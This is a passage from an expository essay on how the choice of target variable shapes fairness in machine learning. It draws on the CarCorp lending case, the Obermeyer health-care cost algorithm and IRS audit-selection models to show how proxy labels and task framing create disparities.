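Under the matching task, the model gives those three dealers a fairly high probability and sends her details to the most likely one. Under the above-500 task, a model that works perfectly puts her below the line, and no dealer receives her details. A confusion matrix would count her as a true negative, a correct result, so she would get her loan only if the model made a mistake about her. How she appears in the training data also depends on which supplier recorded her. In a 451–500 band she is a clear example of "below 500", but in a 476–525 band she is one of the people the data scientist deleted.

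So matching looks fairer, at least to her. But another applicant might have a score of 520 and live in a part of town that dealers have usually avoided, for reasons unrelated to whether people there repay their loans. A matching model trained on those refusals will predict more of them, and his details may never reach a dealer. The above-500 task doesn't depend on the dealers' habits, so it could send his details to dealers who have never considered someone like him.

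Passi and Barocas conclude that neither task is plainly fairer. Matching is better if the priority is to give each person the most chances to borrow, and the cut-off may be better if it is to avoid repeating dealers' biases. The argument for the cut-off seems weaker, since it depends on credit scores being less skewed than dealers' decisions, and nothing in the case shows that they are. Neither task accounts for the terms of the loan. People with poor credit often struggle to negotiate interest rates, and a ruinous loan would count as a success under either model.

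Nobody on the team debated any of this. They discussed the target at length, but as a matter of business requirements, available data and cost. In one exchange in Passi and Jackson's account, the team came close to an ethical question, whose application to believe, but treated it as data cleaning. The data scientist noticed more than 50,000 applicants who earned over $5,000 a month, assumed that people with that income wouldn't need this kind of loan, and wanted to "fix" the records. Two senior colleagues stopped him because a well-paid person may have debts or a past bankruptcy.

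This case helps to interpret the silence in the previous section's interviews, because it shows that a team can spend weeks choosing a target without anyone thinking of the discussion as being about fairness. It is only one project, and the researchers chose it because its problem formulation was unusually visible, but they saw similar dynamics in several others. The model was never used, so the case provides no measurements of harm, unlike the health-care algorithm in the next section.

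### Why there is no single early moment

Guides such as CRISP-DM treat problem formulation mainly as part of a project's first phase, and advice to consider ethics early tends to assume the same. If CarCorp had held an ethics review in the project's first month, the reviewers would have looked at the matching task and perhaps approved it. The rule that excluded everyone with credit scores below 500 came later, to reconcile incompatible credit bands, and few companies would think to schedule an ethics review for that kind of data fix.

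Data scientists in education and health care also change their target variables as they work. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them about how they had chosen their targets. Most started from the data they had, tried a target and changed it when it fell short. Some borrowed a target from an earlier project or combined several outcomes into one. Others trained on a readily available measure and checked it against a better one available for only a few cases. One interviewee refined the definition of an animal disease 20 to 30 times with a vet. Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found that heart disease was hard to predict, and swapped it for kidney function. Guerdan and colleagues class CarCorp's change of target as a swap of this kind.

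Several of the interviewees had hard cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. The interviewees were more willing to compromise on validity, meaning whether the target measures what it is supposed to measure, partly because no single number captures it. So when a team repeatedly reformulates the problem, the project will tend to move towards whatever is easiest to predict.

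But some late changes fix problems. One interviewee built an essay-scoring tool around the field's standard metric, then discovered that the model never gave the top score, while students rewrote their essays as many as 60 times trying to get it. The interviewee eventually changed the metric. Another had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, then realised that doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already looked ill, whereas the model was meant for everyone who came into the clinic. The team found no way round this and dropped the project.

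Guerdan and colleagues therefore want to support this kind of improvisation rather than replace it with top-down planning. Their sample is small and came from their own professional networks, and participants may have made their past projects sound more thoughtful than they were. Still, their account fits what Passi saw firsthand. It suggests tying ethical review to changes of target rather than to a date. Whenever a team changes its target, someone could write down who is now included and who is left out. When CarCorp switched to the cut-off, one sentence would have been enough to record that people below 500 would no longer reach any dealer.

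### Asking affected people to draw the causal model

Someone still has to notice who is left out and why it matters. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue that product managers, analysts and engineers often lack the experience to do this. Every proxy rests on a theory of cause and effect, and the people who choose the proxy draw that theory from their own lives. The paper proposes that the people a system will affect should help build the theory, using a method called community-based system dynamics.

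Participants begin with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect the things they think influence each other. A plus sign means the two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign means one falls when the other rises. In Martin and colleagues' lending example, payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher average score brings the group more loans, and so more borrowers, who make further payments and sometimes default.

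The group can then turn the drawing into a stock-and-flow diagram. The diagram separates quantities that build up over time, such as the number of borrowers, from the flows that increase or reduce them, such as new loans and repayments. After adding numbers, the group can run the diagram as a simulation to try out a policy. The organisers also teach participants to use the tools, so that they can challenge the model as well as supply information for it.

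A diagram like this could have been useful at CarCorp. Someone with a credit score below 500 who can't get a loan can't make the payments that would raise the score, so the cut-off would help keep people below it. Borrowers may well see that sooner than an analyst trying to reconcile credit bands.

Martin and colleagues say that involving African Americans with experience of the US health-care system would probably have prevented a well-known mistake, the use of health-care spending as a proxy for need. That is plausible but easy to say in hindsight, and the paper reports no machine-learning project that tested the method.

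Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, did try it on machine-learning algorithms that help diagnose illness. Eight people joined one or more of four monthly video calls. The organisers' initial goal was to improve the algorithm's accuracy. During the first call, the participants changed the goal to improving the share of people with a condition who get effective treatment, the kind of change Martin and colleagues hope for.

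In the resulting simulation, the algorithm unexpectedly appeared to work better for Black patients, even though the group had set it to be less accurate for them. Patients with less trust in medicine were less likely to come back after a wrong all-clear, so fewer of the algorithm's mistakes were discovered. Under a policy of collecting more training data for each group until the algorithm seemed good enough for that group, collection therefore stopped too soon for Black patients.

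This warning is useful for anyone who monitors a medical model, but it follows from assumptions that the group built in. Kuhlberg and colleagues had no deployed system to check it against. They also advocate the method, and two of them co-wrote the Martin paper. The participants had volunteered after a workshop on system dynamics, so they may have been more willing than most people to draw diagrams.

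*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, applied a related mapping method to a tool that caseworkers use to assess eligibility for welfare. The researchers worked with eight people from a city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations. Together they identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed by itself, including people's inability to contest wrongful decisions. But the tool applies written rules instead of learning from data, it was already in use, and no one took part as a welfare recipient. The study supports the idea that outsiders can notice hazards, but it doesn't show that they can change a prediction task while it is still being chosen.

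The strongest tests of community-based system dynamics come from public health. In a trial in Victoria, Australia, researchers randomly assigned ten communities to start using the method against childhood obesity either at once or four years later. *Four-Year Behavioral, Health-Related Quality of Life, and BMI Outcomes* (2021) reports that the share of overweight children in the communities that started at once fell for two years and then rose again. Even so, children in those communities ate less takeaway food and had a better quality of life than the comparison group. Jacobs, Strugnell and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a community-based intervention on weight*, found that the effect on physical activity was 22.5 percentage points larger in better-off schools than in poorer ones. The trial was not designed to detect such differences, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the finding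 is a reason to doubt that participation alone spreads benefits evenly.

A second trial, which the pandemic badly disrupted, trained local people to run the workshops. Allender, Gaskin and colleagues (2024), in *Three-year behavioural, health-related quality of life, and body mass index outcomes*, found no significant effect on children's weight but some gains in boys' quality of life. Both trials measured what happened after communities had drawn their maps and acted on them. The most important question for choosing a target variable is whether those maps were more accurate than ones experts would have drawn alone, and neither trial tested this.

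Allender and colleagues also report a suspicion that the first trial's early progress on weight reversed because outside researchers had cut back their support after two years. A machine-learning team that consults people only at the start runs a similar risk. CarCorp's applicants could have helped design the matching task and been satisfied with it, but had no say weeks later, when an analyst suggested a cutoff of 500.

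## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

CarCorp never used its credit model, so nobody could measure whom the chain of proxies would have hurt. American health systems used a model with a similar flaw on a very large scale. It helped choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra primary-care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers rely on software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

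Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools. They worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, which outsiders usually can't see in commercial software, as well as the patients' later medical records. The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

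The algorithm scored each patient once a year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, procedures and costs. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically referred patients above the 97th percentile to the programme. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

### The same score, but sicker patients

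If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should be about equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues first compared the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. They also compared test results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement. At a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

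To measure the effect on admissions, they simulated an algorithm without the gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the target variable. The algorithm's makers had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions as White patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more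 emergency visits and dialysis. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Trust also matters, and in one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

Write *R* for the risk score, *C* for next year's cost and *H* for the number of chronic conditions. E[*C* | *R*, Black] is the average cost of Black patients with a given score. The findings are then:

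- E[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*C* | *R*, White]
- E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, White]

Both lines use the same fairness criterion, a version of the sufficiency condition from earlier sections. The algorithm meets this criterion when the outcome is cost but not when it is illness.

### Why a final check would pass the model

An invented example shows how a perfectly accurate model can do this. Two groups of 600 people are equally ill. In each group, 100 people have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to six. Doctors spend $2,000 a year per condition on group A, but only $1,500 on group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments. The model predicts spending on each person exactly, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted spending is at least $6,000.

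| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 600 | 600 |
| People with three or more conditions | 400 | 400 |
| Admitted | 400 | 300 |
| Wrongly left out, judged by spending | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly left out, judged by illness (three or more conditions) | 0 | 100 |
| False negative rate, judged by illness | 0% | 25% |

The programme has turned away 100 people in group B who are as ill as people it admitted from group A. The model needs no information about group membership to produce this result, because last year's bills already differ between the groups. The model makes no mistakes when judged by spending. The selection rates are 67% and 50%, but the shares of people who really cost $6,000 or more also differ, so an auditor could reasonably attribute the gap to different base rates.

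A more sophisticated accuracy or error-rate test would not reveal the injustice, because it would still use only the predictions, the recorded outcomes and, if it compares groups, group membership. These data could be identical in a world where group B gets all the care it needs and costs less to treat because its illnesses are milder. Every such test would then give the same result in both worlds, although only one is unjust. Testing on held-out data would not help, because its labels come from the same billing system as the training labels.

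Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this fault label choice bias in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations. It is a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict (its ideal target) and what it does predict (its actual target). They write that no basic check will reveal it, and that somebody has to state the ideal target and judge the algorithm against it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) also describe it as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*.

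The playbook reports that, in work with dozens of organisations, this fault was far more common than poor performance on the right target. This is consultants' experience and may not be typical, but the examples are varied. Emergency departments rank arriving patients partly by how many resources each is likely to use, which differs by race and insurance even among equally urgent cases. At one hospital, the ranking detected critical conditions much better in White patients. Clinics predict who will miss an appointment using records that don't distinguish people who chose not to come from people who couldn't get there.

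### When more information makes things worse

Checking models against the wrong label can also make the worse of two look better. Suppose the programme in the example trains a second model on spending but gives it only each person's number of conditions. This model will predict $1,750 per condition for everybody, the average of the two groups, so it treats equally ill people alike. But among people with a predicted cost of $7,000, those in group A will cost $8,000 and those in group B $6,000, so an audit against spending would show a bias in favour of group B.

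Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general result of this kind. Their leading example is arrests as a proxy for crime, but the theorem covers any proxy. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy used for training, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* a possible extra input. Suppose *Z* changes the model's predictions of *Y′*, and the prediction is linear in *Z*. Then leaving *Z* out gives better predictions of *Y* if either of these holds:

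- E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] = 0
- E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] and E[Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)] have opposite signs

Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, past spending meets the first condition. Once the model includes the number of medical conditions a person has, past spending adds no information about illness and only indicates who gets less care.

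Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential originals. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more people who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. A hospital that can't get a better label could still use this method, but it would have to consider what causes spending. The theorem depends on a relationship with the true outcome that can't be determined from cost data alone.

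### Looking for faults in the labels

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness metrics often admit the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. More recent work has begun to measure it, especially in medical imaging, where the label is often an outline a person or program drew around an organ or tumour.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, look for places where a model's confident prediction differs from the outline it was given. If the differences cluster in one group and mostly run in one direction, such as outlines that are too tight, the labels are suspect. This can work because the image is separate evidence of where the organ is, but they call the results proxy estimates because the model may have systematic errors of its own. The method seems unlikely to help with spending, because the bills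 accurately record what people's care cost and so contain no mistakes for it to find.

Faulty labels can also raise false alarms. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found that flawed automated labels led to incorrect measurements of a breast-scan model's bias against younger patients, which they call a "Biased Ruler" effect. In a study of neck scans, *False Confidence* (2026), automated labels reduced the variation within age groups, which made a statistically insignificant difference between the groups appear significant. Small groups are especially vulnerable to label errors. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), when label errors were introduced at the same rate throughout the data, the percentage change in calibration error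 was 1.5 times as large for the minority group as for the majority.

At least one software package now guards against the simplest form of the mistake. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before deployment, specifies that the measure of need should be independent of the training label, come from outside the training pipeline and make sense to a clinician. If a user supplies the training label instead, the package displays a warning and leaves the equity test out of its overall pass mark. If the result changes with the measure of need, the user should look for a better measure. A team that had tested the cost algorithm this way would at least have needed some data on illness.

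### What changed when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target, and none used race as an input. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
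| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though the models look nearly interchangeable on the usual measures. Each does fairly well at finding the patients the others were built to find, so someone choosing a target by predictive performance would have had little reason to notice the difference.

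The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve than the better-known 46.5%. The swapping simulation that produced the 46.5% used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

Doctors at the hospital could also enrol patients at their discretion, but this late safeguard made little difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random from those with similar scores. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

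After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the same sample, inputs and training process, but replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on past data, and the paper describes a wider rollout only as a plan.

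The fault was technically simple to fix, even though the product was already in use across the country. Finding it was harder because that required a rare dataset and researchers who thought to compare the algorithm's scores with how sick patients were.

A late fix can also leave the target unchanged. In the two-group example, the programme could remove the unfairness by admitting people from group B at $4,500 instead of $6,000. But to find that figure, it would first have to measure illness, and it would then already have the data for a better target.

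Adjusting for one group would also leave other errors in place. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the synthetic records after converting the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The prediction averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual 1.36. But it was 0.78 too low for the third of records belonging to people with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too high for healthier people. It also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. Part of this gap arose because Black patients were more often in the very sick group, for whom the prediction was too low regardless of race. The rest was a gap between Black and White patients with similar medical histories.

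Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their target. The one trained on cost overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, and the one trained on illness showed no such gap. Changing the target also shrank the racial gap to 0.13 conditions. A separate cut-off for Black patients would not have reduced the gender gap.

Predicting chronic conditions is better than predicting cost, but some differences between Black and White patients remain. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares groups by how readily a model can learn from their data. Among high-risk patients, the two groups differed significantly on this measure when the target was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, they differed for every target.

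### Is illness the right target?

One reply to the study is that cost is what some users legitimately want to know. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) accepts spending forecasts as a basis for insurance prices and financial reserves, while cautioning that they may be the wrong way to choose who gets extra care. The American government also pays private Medicare plans more for members who are likely to cost more. (Even there the formula can be fairer or less fair: Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) describes research that found ways to reduce racial disparities in these payments without disrupting the system.)

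Care management is partly meant to save money, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict total cost reasonable. But the programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore seems a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that cares only about its budget. In the experiment, predicting avoidable cost raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

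A harder objection is that being ill is different from being likely to benefit. A nurse's phone calls may do a great deal for someone with newly diagnosed diabetes and very little for someone with six advanced diseases. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and both the cost model and the illness model depend on that assumption. To test it, a hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme. Without that comparison, the study is strong evidence that equally ill people had unequal chances of help, but much weaker evidence of how much the algorithm harmed their health. The playbook's claim that retrained algorithms work better "for everyone" also goes too far, because places are limited and each newly admitted patient displaces someone else.

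Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, want designers to judge algorithms by how much they benefit patients instead of by gaps in error rates. But their review shows that predictions of benefit can also be biased. One lung-cancer model predicts the years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of disadvantages in income and where they live, and these disadvantages may lead the model to predict a smaller gain for them.

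Illness labels have errors as well. People get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor, as the playbook notes, and even blood pressure readings are missing for those who never come in. If Black patients are diagnosed less often, the true gap in health was larger than the one the study measured, so this flaw doesn't weaken the case against the cost algorithm. But the replacement would still overlook people with undiagnosed illness. Coots and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where a label based on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed it could understate the risk in groups with less access to care. The survey they used largely avoids this problem because it included a blood test.

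Few hospitals can test everyone. One organisation in the playbook wanted to find people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The common approach is to train a model on all patients, which in effect assumes that anyone without a test has a low level. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested people, applied it to everyone else and posted home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns predicting heart disease from electrical recordings, gives a reason to be careful about training only on tested people: selective testing can make an outcome look predictable among them when the model's inputs carry only a weak signal of it. The home kits are therefore essential, because they supply labels for people doctors had never tested.

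### Cost scores since 2019

The study has not ended the practice. Coots and colleagues still describe predicting medical expenses as a "common strategy" for choosing care-management patients, though they cite the 2019 study itself for this. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) is more direct evidence, because it presents new cost models for high-need patients, a group that health systems single out for cost-management programmes. Its stated aim is to make cost predictions more accurate and equitable across different kinds of patients, but a cost model can be equally accurate for everyone and still have the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

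## US tax audits: predicting whether someone underpaid or by how much

A tax audit produces a figure for how much tax a person failed to report. A data scientist can use that figure to train a model that predicts either whether someone underpaid or by how much. Switching between these tasks doesn't require a different kind of label, as repairing the health-care algorithm did because medical bills don't measure unmet need. Researchers working with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, built both kinds of model. They also added standard fairness constraints to the first kind, so a fairness fix can be compared with a change of task on the same data.

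Americans calculate their own tax, and the IRS audits few of them. Between 2010 and 2016, the audit rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, and for people earning $1 million to $5 million it fell from about 8% to 2.2%. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found that by 2014 the IRS was auditing the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. Yet random audits showed that the share of people who underpay rises with income and the highest earners underpay by the largest sums.

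The fairness metrics in earlier sections mostly concern horizontal equity, or treating similar people alike. Black and colleagues studied vertical equity, which means appropriately different treatment for people who differ in something relevant, such as income. What counts as appropriate is a value judgement. The researchers measured whether audit rates rise with income and how closely a model's selections match those of an "oracle", an imaginary model that has the true figure for everyone's underpayment and selects the largest.

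### Two ways to rank a tax return

Let *D* be the tax a person failed to report and *X* the information the IRS has when it decides whom to audit. Black and colleagues ignored errors of $200 or less.

- **Classification** ranks returns by Pr(*D* > $200 | *X*), the probability of a significant underpayment.
- **Regression** ranks returns by E[*D* | *X*], the average underpayment to expect.

Suppose one tax return has an 80% chance of understating the tax owed by $500, another has a 20% chance of understating it by $20,000, and each is otherwise correct. The expected underpayment is $400 (0.8 × $500) for the first return and $4,000 (0.2 × $20,000) for the second. A classifier that predicts whether someone underpaid ranks the first return higher, while a regression model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher.

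Auditing a thousand returns like the first would bring in $400,000 and trouble 200 people who had done nothing wrong, while auditing a thousand like the second would bring in $4 million and trouble 800. A classifier is therefore a reasonable choice for an agency that wants to leave honest people alone.

But a classifier also favours returns that are easy to judge. If rich people's finances are harder to predict, the model will seldom assign any one of them a high probability of having underpaid, even when the likely underpayment is large. Black and colleagues point out that this alone can push audits towards people with lower incomes.

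### A constraint or a new task

Black and colleagues used about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS had picked these taxpayers at random and examined their returns line by line, so the labels didn't depend on whom officials already suspected. The researchers trained their models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the taxpayers, and the researchers counted the top 0.644% as audited, to match the average audit rate in those years.

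The simplest model was linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted facts about a return and resembles the IRS's historical method. The others, random forests and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns.

The researchers then tried to make the random forest classifier fairer across ten income groups of equal size. They used the Fairlearn toolkit to train one version with equal selection rates across the groups, one with equal true positive rates, and one with equal true and false positive rates. In a fourth version, they left the classifier unchanged but used its scores to choose audits so that no income group had a lower audit rate than the group below it. The table gives the estimated yearly results nationwide.

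| Model | Revenue ($ billion) | Audits that found no significant error | Cost to the IRS ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple linear classifier | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 |
| Random forest classifier | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| The same, equal selection rates | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 |
| The same, equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 |
| The same, equal true and false positive rates | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 |
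| The same, audit rate may not fall as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| Random forest regression | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 |

Only 3.5% of the unconstrained random forest classifier's audits were needless, but it selected nobody from the richest fifth of taxpayers. Equalising the error rates moved some audits up the income scale, though still too few at the very top, and lost about 80% of the revenue. Training for equal selection rates didn't produce equal audit rates. The constraint applies to the model's predictions across all taxpayers, but the IRS audits only the few at the top of the list, where the constraint may not hold.

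The rule about rising audit rates cost much less, at $50 million. But under it, the model gave every group from the fourth upwards the same audit rate, the lowest the rule allowed for the richer groups, and its choices had almost nothing in common with the oracle's.

With regression, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, close to the oracle's pattern, and revenue was more than three times that of the unconstrained classifier. No constraint on the classifier achieved either result. Regression also led to more needless audits, 233 per thousand instead of 35, although these would fall mostly on people with higher incomes.

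Classification is only part of the problem. The simple linear classifier raised twice as much revenue as the random forest classifier, and its audit rates also rose roughly with income. The random forest was more accurate but did worse because it was better at finding near-certain small errors. These results also mean that the IRS's older scoring method probably doesn't explain why the agency audited so many poor people. Black and colleagues suspect other policy and modelling choices.

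The comparison is a little lopsided because only the classifier had constraints. A regression model with a constraint might have done better still. The random audits are also known to miss some evasion by the rich, so the data may understate what regression could find.

### Racial disparity without race in the data

An overlapping team, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), then looked at race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it doesn't collect information about race or use it to select returns.

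The researchers therefore had to estimate race from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, using public data on how common each is among Black and non-Black people. If *F*, *S* and *G* are the first name, surname and neighbourhood, then

Pr(Black | *F*, *S*, *G*) ∝ Pr(*F* | Black) × Pr(*S* | Black) × Pr(*G* | Black) × Pr(Black).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Calculating the same product for non-Black people and scaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives a probability. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue. So the team checked the estimates against voter records for about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where many people state their race when they register to vote. The two matched reasonably well.

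The range from 2.9 to 4.7 comes from two ways of using these probabilities. The first counts someone with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a ratio of 2.9. This method understates the gap because, in the North Carolina data, Black taxpayers faced more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black.

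The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probability and compares the line's values at 0 and 1, which gives 4.7. This overstates the gap because, even among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability were audited more often, perhaps because they were poorer. The true figure should lie between the two methods' estimates.

Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment that tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is "refundable", meaning the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Time reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the credit but faced 43% of the audits concerning it. They also claim the credit more often than others do, but that accounts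 for only about a fifth of the overall gap.

### Which money to look for

Black claimants underpaid more on average, but this doesn't fully explain the difference in audit rates, because the IRS audited them at higher rates than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate choosing claimants by different targets while auditing the same share of them, 1.45%.

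| How the IRS chooses which claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| True total underpayment (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

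All four simulated targets concern dollar amounts. Two include every source of unpaid tax, and two count only refundable credits that people claimed but weren't entitled to. Switching between the two pairs reverses the racial gap in audit rates, and the model that predicts overclaimed credits produces audit rates very close to the real ones. The researchers conclude that much of the gap comes from a policy of pursuing overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

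The two targets select people who make different mistakes. Among the returns the credit oracle chose, 80% claimed a child who didn't qualify. The rules are complicated. For example, a man who lives with his partner and helps support her child generally can't claim the child if the couple is unmarried. Black Americans are less likely to be married, which may be one reason an estimated 27% of Black claimants made this kind of error, compared with 16% of others.

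The total-underpayment oracle mostly found people with hidden business income. Some had incomes well above the limit for the credit but reported so little that they appeared to qualify. The returns with the largest sums disproportionately belonged to non-Black taxpayers. A model based only on credits gives these people low priority because it leaves out most of what they owe.

The policy accounts for only part of the gap. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. Part of the rest seems to come from poor predictions. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns and 37% on other claimants' returns. In one simulation, the researchers took the model that predicted overclaimed credits and removed six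 inputs whose distributions differed markedly by race. The gap shrank substantially, and the model found about as much overclaiming as before. So a team that can't change the task may still be able to reduce the harm.

Elzayn and colleagues also tested whether the choice between classification and regression explained the racial gap, and found that it didn't. Classification increased the gap when the target was total underpayment but reduced it when the target was overclaimed credits. Regression is therefore not always fairer, although it was the better choice in the income study. For race, the important choice was whether to predict total underpayment or overclaimed credits.

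### When cheap audits win

The IRS has a practical reason to audit poorer people, because it can do so cheaply by post. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing someone who claims the credit costs the agency $23.09 on average, or $369.70 if the person has substantial business income. Applying these costs to the two hypothetical returns reverses their order again. The $400 return yields about $17 per dollar spent on the audit, while the $4,000 return yields about $11. An agency should therefore choose the $4,000 return if its number of audits is fixed, but the $400 return if its budget is fixed.

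In a national analysis, Black and colleagues found that audits of the richest tenth could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they set a budget of $125 million and chose the returns with the best ratio of predicted reward to cost, the audits fell almost entirely on people with low incomes, even when a regression model made the predictions. When they ignored cost and worked down each model's list until the money ran out, the regression model's list raised $2.2 billion and the classifier's raised $3.7 billion, so regression needs a larger budget to deliver its advantage.

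This is a serious objection, but the low cost of postal audits is partly a policy choice. If a person doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim, which saves it from having to investigate. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits of the credit in which up to 75% of the people audited were judged to have broken the rules because they didn't reply, the letter never arrived or the reply was insufficient. Some of them may have been entitled to the money. The IRS also often freezes a refund during an audit, which can leave a poor family short of rent. These harms are not included in the agency's return on cost.

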